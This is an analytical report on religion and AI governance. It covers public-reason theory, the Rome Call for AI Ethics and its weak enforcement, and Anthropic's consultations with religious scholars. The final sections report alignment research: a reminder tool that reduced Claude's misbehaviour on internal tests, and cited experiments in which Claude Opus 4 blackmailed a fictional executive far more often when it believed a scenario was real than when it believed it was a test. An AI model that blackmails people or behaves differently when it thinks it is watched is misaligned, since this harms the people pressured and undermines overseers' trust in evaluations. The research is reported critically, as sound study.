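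A private company's meeting with theologians presumably belongs to the background culture too, so citing Rawls against Anthropic's consultations applies his theory beyond its intended scope. The theory concerns a political society that people enter by birth and leave by death, while a user can switch chatbots in a minute. Applying it would be more reasonable if schools and welfare offices adopted one company's model and people had to use it.

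Rawls also lets people offer religious arguments in political debate at any time, provided that "in due course" somebody supplies public reasons sufficient to support the same proposal. He calls this condition the proviso. He admits that he has no precise rule for when it must be met or by whom, and thinks people must work this out in practice. He sees a benefit in religious argument, because it shows other citizens that believers have their own reasons to support democracy. His examples of religious argument in politics are the abolitionists and the American civil rights movement, who argued from scripture for conclusions that basic constitutional values also supported.

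Rawls holds that a complete secular account of the good life, such as a humanist or utilitarian one, does not provide public reasons any more than a religion does. Replacing the bishop on an AI regulator with a moral philosopher would therefore not solve the problem.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Religion in the Public Sphere*, thinks the proviso is too demanding for believers. Faith sustains every part of a devout person's life, and many believers cannot set it aside to find a parallel secular argument. A state that protects this way of living should not require them to separate themselves from their faith whenever they join a public debate. Habermas therefore lets ordinary citizens argue in purely religious language, but only secular reasons count in parliaments, courts and ministries. Religious insights must be translated into generally accessible terms before they reach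 these institutions. Secular citizens must help with the translation and be open to the possibility that a religious argument contains some truth.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, replies in The Immanent Frame's *Inclusion and accountability in the public sphere* that this only moves the burden to secular citizens. A citizen who sincerely thinks religious claims are empty would have to keep that belief out of public debate, which is the kind of self-censorship Habermas wanted to spare believers. Finlayson, in *Rawls and Habermas on Religion and Public Reason*, thinks Habermas's objections do not apply to Rawls's view when it is properly understood, and reports that nearly all commentators find the two positions essentially the same.

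### The test case of machines that kill

A ban on machines deciding to kill people illustrates the difference. At the Geneva talks in November 2026, the Holy See called for a moratorium and a binding treaty, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). Suppose a parliament then debates a national ban, and a bishop with a seat there supports it.

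The bishop might begin by arguing from Genesis that God made every person in his own image, so no machine may judge whether a person should die. Rawls would allow this as long as public reasons follow. Leo's argument in the encyclical sounds less religious. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* quotes him as writing that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, responsibility and recognising the other as a person. But this is a claim in moral philosophy, and a citizen who thinks good judgment is a kind of calculation could reasonably reject it, so by Rawls's standard it also needs public reasons.

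Such support is easy to find in arguments that don't depend on religious belief. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the same Geneva conference for binding rules to protect civilians and prevent unnecessary suffering. Leo argues that weapons which are easy to deploy make war more feasible. A lawyer could add that courts need a person to hold responsible for an unlawful killing.

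These reasons may not support the same ban, however. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do in ten years' time, protecting civilians would become a reason to permit them, while the arguments from Genesis and conscience would be unaffected. Rawls requires public reasons sufficient for the actual proposal, and civilian casualties would justify a ban only until the machines improve. A permanent ban would have to rest on legal responsibility, or on an idea of dignity that people of any faith or none could accept.

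Habermas's approach could help find that idea. Outside parliament, in a sermon or a newspaper, the bishop can argue from Genesis. Secular readers should ask whether the passage contains something they have missed, perhaps that being killed by the decision of a thing that cannot recognise you as a person is a particular wrong. If believers and non-believers together translate this into a claim anyone can examine, it can pass the filter. Inside the chamber, the bishop must use the translated version, and Habermas would let the presiding officer strike the original from the minutes.

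Neither theory gives much support to a religious seat on a body that makes law. On either view, a bishop's distinctive contribution comes earlier, in the debate that supplies the arguments, and once a vote is near a bishop needs the same reasons as everyone else. Both theories still allow the seat, since a religious member can learn to give public reasons as well as anyone, but they reject the claim that the member deserves a vote because of special access to the truth.

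### Designs for a limited role

The mildest compromise is testimony without a vote. Article 17 of one of the EU's founding treaties obliges the EU to hold a regular dialogue with churches and with philosophical and non-religious organisations. The European Parliament held one such session, on AI and health, on 9 June 2026. According to Humanists UK's *Humanists helping to shape global AI regulations* (2026), the speakers included Catholic, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and humanist representatives, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Liam Whitton of Humanists UK asked members to close a legal gap on companion apps marketed to lonely people, and raised concerns about a plan to delay rules on high-risk systems by up to 26 months. He drew partly on the experience of humanist carers who support patients in Britain and the Netherlands.

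This design satisfies both Rawls and Habermas and treats the non-religious equally, but it gives speakers no power over the vote. Members of the Parliament could listen to Whitton and then vote as they had planned. Requiring legislators to answer each recommendation in writing would help a little. The design may also hide disagreement. Whitton remarked that the speakers had started from different values and "arrived in the same place", but agreement is easier in short speeches about being human-centric than in an argument over whether a chatbot may discuss assisted dying.

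Mixed panels go further by bringing religious and non-religious members together to produce joint advice. The AI Faith and Civil Society Commission is one, and Humanists UK takes part through Kate Devlin, an AI expert at King's College London. Such a panel can question witnesses over months and notice when its members really disagree, as bioethics committees have tried to do for decades. But joint advice needs wording that everyone will sign, which makes it less clear what any one tradition thinks. Somebody also has to allocate the seats. One seat per faith would give Britain's few thousand Zoroastrians the same weight as its millions of Christians, while proportional seats would leave the Zoroastrians with none. Either rule leaves out people who belong to no organisation.

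Citizens' assemblies answer that complaint by replacing leaders with ordinary people, chosen at random to match the population on features such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and interest groups, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Believers make up roughly the same share of the assembly as of the population, and they include women, doubters and people who rarely attend services. Ireland's assembly considered the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion in 2016 and 2017. It heard from the Catholic bishops and Atheist Ireland, among others, but only its members voted.

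The assembly loses expertise, since a randomly chosen Jew may know little about Jewish law, and organisers can only partly make up for this by calling rabbis as witnesses. Small faiths can also be left out by chance. A purely random assembly of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and about a 61 per cent chance for a group that makes up half a per cent. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but then they are choosing which groups count, which is the problem the lottery was meant to avoid.

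The last proposals are conditions that could apply to any of these bodies. One is to publish the advice together with the company's or government's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Green recalls that after one of Anthropic's sessions there was still a question of what to do with the information, and a duty to reply in public would force somebody to decide. Publication would also make participants somewhat less candid. A scholar who privately thinks his tradition could tolerate a practice may not want his congregation to read that, and a company will show less of an unreleased model to people who must report on it.

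Disclosure of funding would show who paid for the flights, fees and research grants. Rawls wanted public deliberation free from "the curse of money", meaning campaign donations, but a theology institute that depends on a laboratory's grant has a similar problem. Honest participants could easily comply, but disclosure would probably embarrass the wrong ones, because a small temple that could not afford the air fare would look bought while a wealthy church that paid its own way would look independent.

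Fixed terms, say three years without renewal, would limit how attached advisers can become to colleagues, access and status, but they would also waste what advisers learn. An imam who needs a year to understand how a company trains its models has two years left to use that knowledge. The company's staff stay on, and by his last meeting they may be discussing a system that did not exist when he joined.

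## The Rome Call for AI Ethics and whether it binds those who sign

A signed pledge is the weakest form of involvement described so far, but it has the longest record in AI. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the Call has had time to change how they build and sell AI.

The Call has no legal force, as Tech Monitor notes. It could still bind a company in a weaker sense if the company behaves differently because it signed. Its executives might feel obliged to keep their word, its engineers might cite the text in arguments with the sales department, or the company might fear a public rebuke from the Vatican.

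### From five signatures to eleven religions

The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Call on 28 February 2020, at the end of a congress in Rome. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists five original signatories: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister of innovation.

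Paglia wanted to build a movement that other public bodies, industries and groups would join, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Speeches*. Smith described his signature more narrowly. In The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020), he said that it "affirms our commitment" to develop AI with a focus on ethical issues, but a company can affirm a commitment without changing anything.

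Pope Francis created the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 to spread the Call. The foundation is a non-profit in Vatican City and works as an arm of the Academy (Holy See Press Office, *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2024). Universities began to sign in numbers in October 2022, when eight signed at a summit at the University of Notre Dame.

Representatives of several religions first signed the call together at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), Paglia signed with Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, who represented the chairman of the United Arab Emirates' fatwa council. In April 2024 Cisco signed after an audience with Francis. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England six days later, according to *Light of Truth*.

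The largest Rome Call event was in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. Eleven religions took part, and the sixteen new signatories included Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) cites a Pew estimate that 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religion, and concludes that the Call now represents "most people on the planet". That doesn't follow, because few of those people have heard of the Call and hardly any of them chose the leaders who signed it.

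The Call's text is thin because the agreement is so broad. Andrea Ciucci, the priest who helped coordinate the event and is the Foundation's secretary general, told Religion News Service that religions which sat down to discuss theology would "never get out of it alive". He said they could sit at the same table to do something for humanity (*In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, carried by Christian Today). Francis asked the participants to push for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024), but the Call has no clause about weapons.

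Two more technology companies signed in 2025, the chipmaker Qualcomm in June and the business software company Salesforce in October. The signatories since then have been smaller bodies. The RenAIssance Foundation lists a Jesuit online learning institute, a Catholic girls' school in Dallas and a Shia Muslim organisation among the latest.

The RenAIssance Foundation's news for 2026 is mostly about partnerships. In March it presented an agreement with the UN-mandated University for Peace. It also reported that the Academy signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November, although the two had already signed one in 2023. The Foundation has not announced any new technology company joining the Rome Call this year.

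### What the text would require of a frontier developer

The Call has three parts, on ethics, education and rights, followed by six principles. Much of it concerns governments and schools more than companies. The part on education, for example, covers new curricula and offline services for elderly people during the shift to digital. The part on rights encourages regulation of technologies such as facial recognition. It also raises the idea of a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision.

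The Rome Call states, in its section on ethics, that everyone must know when they are dealing with a machine. This is the sentence an outsider could most easily check against a chatbot, and a company whose AI sales agent posed as a human would plainly break it. The six principles are harder to break, though signatories and journalists quote them far more often.

The full text of the Rome Call requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle", but the summary below it sets a stricter transparency standard, that they be "understandable to all". No frontier model meets the stricter standard, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model gives the answer it does, so a developer who took the summary literally could not release one. A developer could probably comply with the full text by publishing some documentation and funding research into how its models work.

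Under the Rome Call's principle of inclusion, developers must consider everyone's needs so that everyone can benefit. To follow it, a frontier company might test its model in Hausa and Quechua as well as English and keep a cheap version available in poor countries. But the Call does not specify how many languages to test or how much worse the answers in Hausa may be than those in English.

Responsibility is the most useful of the six principles for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. Suppose an agent deletes a small firm's customer records. The company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the firm that switched it on could each blame the others. The full text covers both those who design AI and those who deploy it, so a signatory that sells a product built on another company's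 model cannot disclaim all responsibility. But the text doesn't specify how to divide liability, and a contract that puts all of it on the customer would still leave someone responsible.

The Rome Call's impartiality rule says that AI systems must not follow or create biases. The rule is less firm than it sounds, because a model can treat groups alike by some measures and differently by others. For example, a bank might use a model to predict which loan applicants will default. In group A 20 per cent would default, and in group B 40 per cent would. In both groups, the model catches three-quarters of the defaulters, and four out of five people it flags would default. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, it wrongly flags about 38 of the 800 reliable borrowers in group A (about 5 per cent) and 75 of the 600 in group B (12.5 per cent).

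An honest, careful person in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be refused a loan. No model can equalise all three of these measures while the default rates differ, unless its predictions are perfect. The bank has to decide which inequality to accept, and the Call gives no guidance on that choice.

The principle of reliability is only that AI must be reliable. Religions for Peace (2026) expanded it in June to mean consistent, accurate and trustworthy results, which is clearer but still sets no threshold. One wrong answer in a hundred may be fine for recipes but unacceptable for drug doses, so a developer would need a separate standard for each use.

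The Call's security and privacy principle would oblige a developer to protect its models from theft and its users' conversations from leaks. But the principle refers to "the privacy of users", and a frontier model also learns from web pages about people who have never used it. A woman whose divorce is discussed on an old forum has no clear claim under this principle, though she might have one under the Call's broader language about dignity.

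The Rome Call for AI Ethics appeared before most of today's worries about frontier AI became prominent. It contains no duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and nothing about models that resist human control.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and the Foundation's scientific director, tried to update the Rome Call with an addendum on generative AI, which he presented in Hiroshima. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* restates the six principles for systems that produce text, images, sound and video. It is much more concrete than the original on transparency, requiring that people be able to recognise machine-generated content immediately. It also mentions a need for standards to certify the origin of digital content.

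This demand is hard to meet for text. A user can paste a chatbot's paragraph into an email, and the recipient has no dependable way to tell that a chatbot wrote it. A coalition founded by Microsoft and several other companies in 2021 was already developing standards for images and video.

It is also unclear who has promised to follow the addendum. The Holy See Press Office announced beforehand that the addendum would become an integral part of the Call. That would give new duties to companies that signed in 2020, which may not have agreed to them.

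### What the Foundation can do to a company that breaks its word

The promise is worded more strongly in some texts than in others. In the original text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. In the introduction that now accompanies it, the signatories "committed to request" AI that serves everyone, which is an odd phrase for companies that make AI themselves. On the RenAIssance Foundation's web page *The call*, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles.

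The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* sets out the most detailed terms. An organisation that endorses the Call must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them in its field, publicise the Call and report its initiatives. The Foundation also looks for organisations that have done nothing incompatible with the principles. As rules, these terms leave the following gaps.

- Reporting: a company must report its initiatives, but the terms set no deadline, format or reader. It may choose to report what went well.
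- Monitoring: the terms name nobody who checks the reports or examines a product, and they give an injured user no way to complain.
- Sanctions: there are none.
- Expulsion: past conduct matters for getting in, but there is no procedure for removing a member whose conduct later changes.

Fortune (2020) predicted straight away that critics would find the Rome Call vague and short of enforcement mechanisms, and The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) made that complaint three days later. The Call's authors had described it as a step towards a common understanding. AI and Faith, an American group whose research director compared the Call with a large collection of other ethical statements, gives them credit for this modesty.

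The Foundation would also be awkwardly placed to enforce the Call. It seeks members whose size and credibility can speed up the adoption of its principles, so each famous signature counts as a success and losing one would be a public failure. IBM helped organise the 2022 summit at which the universities signed, and Smith promoted the Call in videos on his social media accounts. The Foundation's mission report describes these events, as well as the joint signing at the Vatican and a research paper on AI and migration, but doesn't assess what any signatory has built.

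A regulator could in theory enforce the Rome Call against companies that sign it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise. It did so against Facebook over privacy, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. But Facebook's promises were specific, such as which apps could see a user's information. A court would be unlikely to find that customers had relied on the Rome Call's statement that AI must be reliable.

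### The companies that have not signed

*Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (Pontifical Academy for Life, 2025) names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the technology leaders that had signed before Salesforce. Of the five companies, only Microsoft is close to the frontier, through its own models and its early and very large investment in OpenAI. IBM trains language models, mostly smaller ones for business customers. Cisco mainly sells networking equipment, Qualcomm chips and Salesforce software.

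Fortune noted in 2020 that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed the Call. Neither the Academy nor the Foundation has since announced a signature from any of them, or from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Most of the companies that build the most capable models have therefore not promised to follow the Call.

Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to the Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so they are not avoiding religious leaders. Perhaps they have not signed the Rome Call because they prefer a conversation they can shape to a text that others wrote in 2020, or because nobody has pressed them to sign. A frontier company would give up little by signing on the present terms, so the fact that it has not signed is only weak evidence that it expects the Call to bind.

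### Looking for an effect

Companies that signed the Call present it as consistent with principles they already held. Qualcomm (2025) said the Call "complements" its existing responsible AI principles, and Cisco's chief executive said it aligned with a core belief of the company. If the Call had changed how they behave, they should be eager to say so, since it would make them look good.

IBM published an article on its part in the Hiroshima event. Its evidence of good conduct is an internal AI ethics board, a set of governance tools and a language model that Stanford researchers had rated as unusually transparent. IBM traces this approach to the Principles for Trust and Transparency, which it introduced in 2018, two years before the Call. Elsewhere, IBM says those principles already included the Call's six.

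Microsoft also adopted six AI principles of its own in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Call's list is nearly the same, with impartiality in place of fairness and responsibility in place of accountability. These ideas were already widespread by the time of the Call. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what those words meant in practice. Companies that signed the Call were mostly repeating principles they had already stated.

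Facial recognition is close to a test of whether the Call binds its signatories, because it is the one technology the Call singles out for regulation. In June 2020, little more than three months after signing, IBM told the US Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Three days later Microsoft, another signatory, said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Crediting the Call with these decisions would require comparing the signatories with companies that had not signed.

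But between those two announcements Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its facial recognition tool for a year. All three companies acted within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, during nationwide protests against racist policing. IBM's letter to Congress cited the company's own principles, not the Vatican's. The protests explain the timing much better than the Call does, and they also explain Amazon's decision.

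Other conduct by signatories fits badly with the Call. Its introduction rejects AI whose sole goal is greater profit or "the gradual replacement of people in the workplace". About two months before Salesforce signed, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast interview that AI agents had let him cut customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff to other jobs. A trade unionist might say the Call was meant to discourage exactly this, but Salesforce could correctly reply that the wording rejects such AI only when replacing people is its sole goal, and that it had other goals.

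In a more serious case, The Guardian and two partner publications reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Such large-scale surveillance is hard to reconcile with the Call's language on dignity and privacy, although its privacy principle protects only "users". Microsoft ordered a review and cut off the unit's access to some services the next month.

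Microsoft did respond, and Smith, who had signed the Call, announced the decision to staff. He said that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and had insisted on this for more than two decades. If so, the rule is much older than the Call, and journalists and protesting employees had to push Microsoft to apply it. The Foundation had no procedure for raising the matter.

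The Call could still have an effect inside the companies that signed it. If an engineer won an argument by reminding a manager that the company had signed, there would be no public record of it. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, says that clients increasingly ask for reassurance about bias and privacy, and a well-known pledge might help a salesperson answer them. That would give companies a commercial reason to behave well, but also a reason to sign and do nothing more.

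Experiments on professional codes make the engineer's story less likely. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave eleven short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, made no observable difference to their decisions. Reading a code is different from having one's employer sign a public pledge, but the result suggests that a text may not change behavior by itself.

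The literature on the Call covers its meaning more than its achievements. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), which concerns the recommender systems that choose what people see online, finds that the principles are hard to turn into concrete design methods. Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025), in *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treat the Call as a case of how ethical norms become established in AI governance.

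The best defence of the Call may be that it has given religious leaders a shared vocabulary for AI, since norms often spread through repetition long before anyone enforces them. Religions for Peace was still using the six principles in its own discussions this June. Bishops are better prepared to question a minister if they can ask who takes responsibility for an AI system's mistakes than if they can only say that technology should serve humanity. This effect is real but limited mainly to the moral authorities.

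### Pledges that somebody checks

A good comparison outside AI is the UN Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption that thousands of companies have joined. Its members must report regularly, and the Compact removes those that don't, which makes it stricter than the Call. Nobody audits the reports. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and found that members did better than non-members only on the more superficial measures, and worse on the costly ones. Companies with poor records may have used membership as an easy way to hide them.

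Frontier companies have made more specific promises than those in the Call. In 2023 several of them made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. More companies joined later. The commitments were concrete enough for researchers to score the companies' public conduct against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, perhaps because signing helps but more likely because the keenest companies signed first. Security of model weights was a conspicuous weakness.

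AI companies' specific promises did not last. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes a July report in which the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grading is probably severe, but outsiders could at least see that the commitments had changed. The Rome Call never set a standard of reliability, so nobody could tell if a signatory quietly lowered its own.

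The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with technology companies that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, adds people to check on the companies. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of these six is among the technology companies that the Academy named as signatories of the Call.

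An outside auditor can see test results and internal records that a bishop or journalist cannot, and can find a breach before it hurts anyone. But the audits' value will depend on minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which do not yet exist and are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as they do for their financial accounts, and a company that joined voluntarily can presumably leave. The Accord improves on the Call in monitoring, but it is too early to say whether it will change anyone's conduct.

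Law has worked faster than the Call. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The Italian government had signed the Call and OpenAI had not, but the regulator acted under European privacy law and didn't need the Call.

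The Foundation could use audits without becoming a regulator. It might ask each company to name one product a year, set its own targets for that product, such as an error rate in each language, and let an outsider check the results. These outsiders could come from the dozens of universities that have signed, many of which employ people to test AI systems. Notre Dame runs a technology ethics laboratory with IBM, so someone else would have to check IBM's product.

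## What AI companies' meetings with religious thinkers have changed

Anthropic has not signed the Rome Call, but it has courted religious leaders more assertively than any other AI company, at least in public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Cosmos Institute counts more than a dozen meetings. Unlike a pledge, which anyone can compare with a company's products, a meeting may leave no written record, so it is harder to find out whether the company did anything differently afterwards.

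### How Anthropic chose its guests

Anthropic published its official account of the meetings, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, on 19 May 2026. The company wrote that it had begun by talking to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It did not name the groups, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether any Muslim scholars attended or which schools of law they belonged to.

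Elizabeth Dias, who covers religion for The New York Times, published a fuller account on 29 September, based on 20 interviews. She reported that Anthropic had hand-picked the participants and had run two-day seminars since March. Many participants had signed nondisclosure agreements, which the company later lifted.

Invitations spread through personal networks. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who runs the American group AI and Faith, got an email. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, heard through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked people to suggest names, Scientific American reported. People tend to recommend colleagues they like and expect to be helpful. This is a sensible way to fill a seminar, but it will rarely bring in someone who thinks the company should stop what it is doing.

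In AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, Cootsona describes one of the seminars. On 30 and 31 March, he and fourteen other Christian scholars met with at least four Anthropic staff at the company's San Francisco headquarters. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who else was there. The rule is much looser than a nondisclosure agreement, which is one reason outsiders know anything about the discussion.

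*NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (Hale, 2026), a Catholic commentator's newsletter article on Dias's findings, repeats her description of a dinner Anthropic hosted in April at an expensive San Francisco restaurant. Guests went home with a handwritten note, a coffee mug and an orange-bound copy of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its model to have. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that Anthropic had been "wining & dining them to the max" while holding them to secrecy.

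Small gifts such as mugs may influence theologians, even if they cannot buy their support. In 2016, Colette DeJong and colleagues found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug company, usually costing less than $20, prescribed more of the drug it was promoting. Doctors who already liked the drug may have been more likely to accept the meal, so the study does not prove that the food changed their minds. It would be similarly hard to tell whether gifts influenced the scholars, because those who agreed to meet Anthropic were probably already curious about it.

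Green said that a few of the Christians first wondered whether Anthropic wanted political allies, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, which reproduces part of a Washington Post report. Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and technology investors and executives close to President Trump had accused it of lobbying for rules that would hurt smaller firms. Brian Boyd's job at the Future of Life Institute is to win religious groups' support for AI regulation, so he is competing with the companies for the same allies. He saw "some aspect of PR" in their outreach, along with a belated sense of obligation and some earnest questioning.

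### What they discussed

Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher, told ABC News (*To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026) that at her meeting, Anthropic's staff explained in lay terms how their models work, and then the religious guests responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. According to the Cosmos Institute, guests also discussed whether a model under threat of shutdown is more like a tool going silent or a creature facing death, and some were visibly shaken.

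Cootsona's notes also cover how Claude should respond to users who say they are in despair, a few of whom may be close to harming themselves. Staff reported that in another discussion a Catholic had suggested Claude remind such a person that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had said that the trouble was attachment and that people have no soul. Somebody proposed training Claude to integrate both answers, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

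He was right to wonder, because a user cannot take comfort both in being an immortal soul whom God loves and in having no soul at all. Claude could ask which tradition, if any, the user belongs to, but someone in despair may not want to answer questions about religion. The safest first reply is probably to ask, as crisis counsellors do, whether the person is in danger now. Religious advice would matter more later in the conversation, when a chaplain might give it better than a chatbot.

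The seminar also covered Claude's apparent distress. Staff showed the guests messages in which the model had apologised for its "complete and utter failure" and written, "I have uninstalled myself again." They suggested that abusive users could cause such outbursts, because the way people treat Claude becomes part of its character. Another possible explanation is that language models learn from human writing, which contains many abject apologies, and that training then rewards them for admitting mistakes. The messages alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

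According to people who attended, the late-March meetings were meant to help refine the constitution. Business Report (2026) explains that the in-house philosopher Amanda Askell wrote the 29,000-word document with other employees after consulting outside experts. Anthropic says that people from various traditions commented on its values while the company was writing it, so religious thinkers may well have influenced it before the seminars began. The company says only that it hopes the seminars might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests, and outsiders cannot trace any sentence of the constitution to a meeting.

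Several guests noticed a change in attitude, which is harder to measure. Sullivan said that a year earlier she would not have believed Anthropic had any interest in religious ethics. David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Judaism and technology who attended a gathering in San Francisco, hopes that Silicon Valley will stop seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026). Cootsona heard staff admit that they could not answer the big questions themselves. He also came away thinking that there is no single room where people make the decisions about AI. If so, staff could listen sincerely in the boardroom while colleagues elsewhere decided what to train and when to release it.

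The Cosmos Institute thinks Anthropic asked its guests the wrong question. Religious schools know a lot about forming people, but the company mostly asked them how to form Claude and gave much less thought to how Claude affects its users. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the company had not measured whether using Claude leaves people thinking better or worse when they are without it. Chloe Lubinski, who leads the company's work with religious and philosophical traditions, called the effect on people's character a vital question but said the answer lay across society. The criticism is strong, because a rabbi who has taught teenagers for thirty years has seen what happens to pupils who copy their homework but has no comparable experience with language models.

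### The reminder tool

Anthropic has described one concrete result of the meetings. In a session with scholars who study neuroscience and the formation of character, participants kept returning to the part other people play in moral development. One example was a mentor, who can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. Another was an Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor, an experienced member whom a newer one can call when tempted to drink. The researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model.

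Researchers gave Claude a tool, meaning a function it could call while it worked, that returned a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before taking a consequential action and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, the model misbehaved at "markedly lower rates" on several of Anthropic's internal alignment tests.

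Anthropic gave no figures. A fall from 40 per cent to 20 or from 2 per cent to 1 could count as markedly lower, but the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to let Claude run a company's accounts. In mid-October the post still said more results would come "soon", and none seem to have appeared since.

The company acknowledges it does not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. A fairly simple experiment could separate the two.

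1. Claude works without the tool.
2. Claude has a tool that returns a blank message.
3. Claude has the tool that returns the reminder.
4. Claude has no tool but reads the same reminder at the start of the task.

If the blank tool worked as well as the real one, stopping to think would explain the result, and the idea of an external conscience would add little. If the reminder at the start worked just as well, Anthropic could put it in the instructions and drop the tool.

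Neither comparison would rule out that Claude might infer from the tool's presence that someone is testing its ethics. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was a test. If the reminder works mainly by making a scenario look like a test, the benefit could disappear once every real task included the same tool.

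Evidence from people only weakly supports the analogy. In a well-known 2008 experiment, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely found that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a later task, while others did. Nineteen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2018 and did not find this effect. The tool may still work for Claude, which is not human and got its reminder during the task, but Anthropic will have to show that with its own measurements.

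Even if the experiment succeeded completely, it would be weak evidence for the value of religious authority in particular, because the idea came from scholars of neuroscience and character, and a good sports psychologist might have suggested it. The experiment does show that a conversation with outsiders can lead to a test within months, which is more than the Rome Call has visibly produced in almost seven years.

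### Which way the influence ran

Dias describes a campaign of private meetings and calls, beginning in the autumn of 2025, in which Anthropic raised the possibility that its models "might be conscious or have moral status". A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, as a dog's do. Anthropic's post of 19 May discusses virtue, character and resilience under pressure but does not mention consciousness.

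Some participants left more open to the idea that an AI system could be conscious. Hale singles out Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America, as the professor who took the question seriously. Camosy had argued years earlier, in *For Love of Animals*, that Catholic teaching on dignity should change how people treat animals. He had already extended moral concern beyond human beings and was likely to be receptive to Anthropic's question, so it is hard to say how much the company persuaded him.

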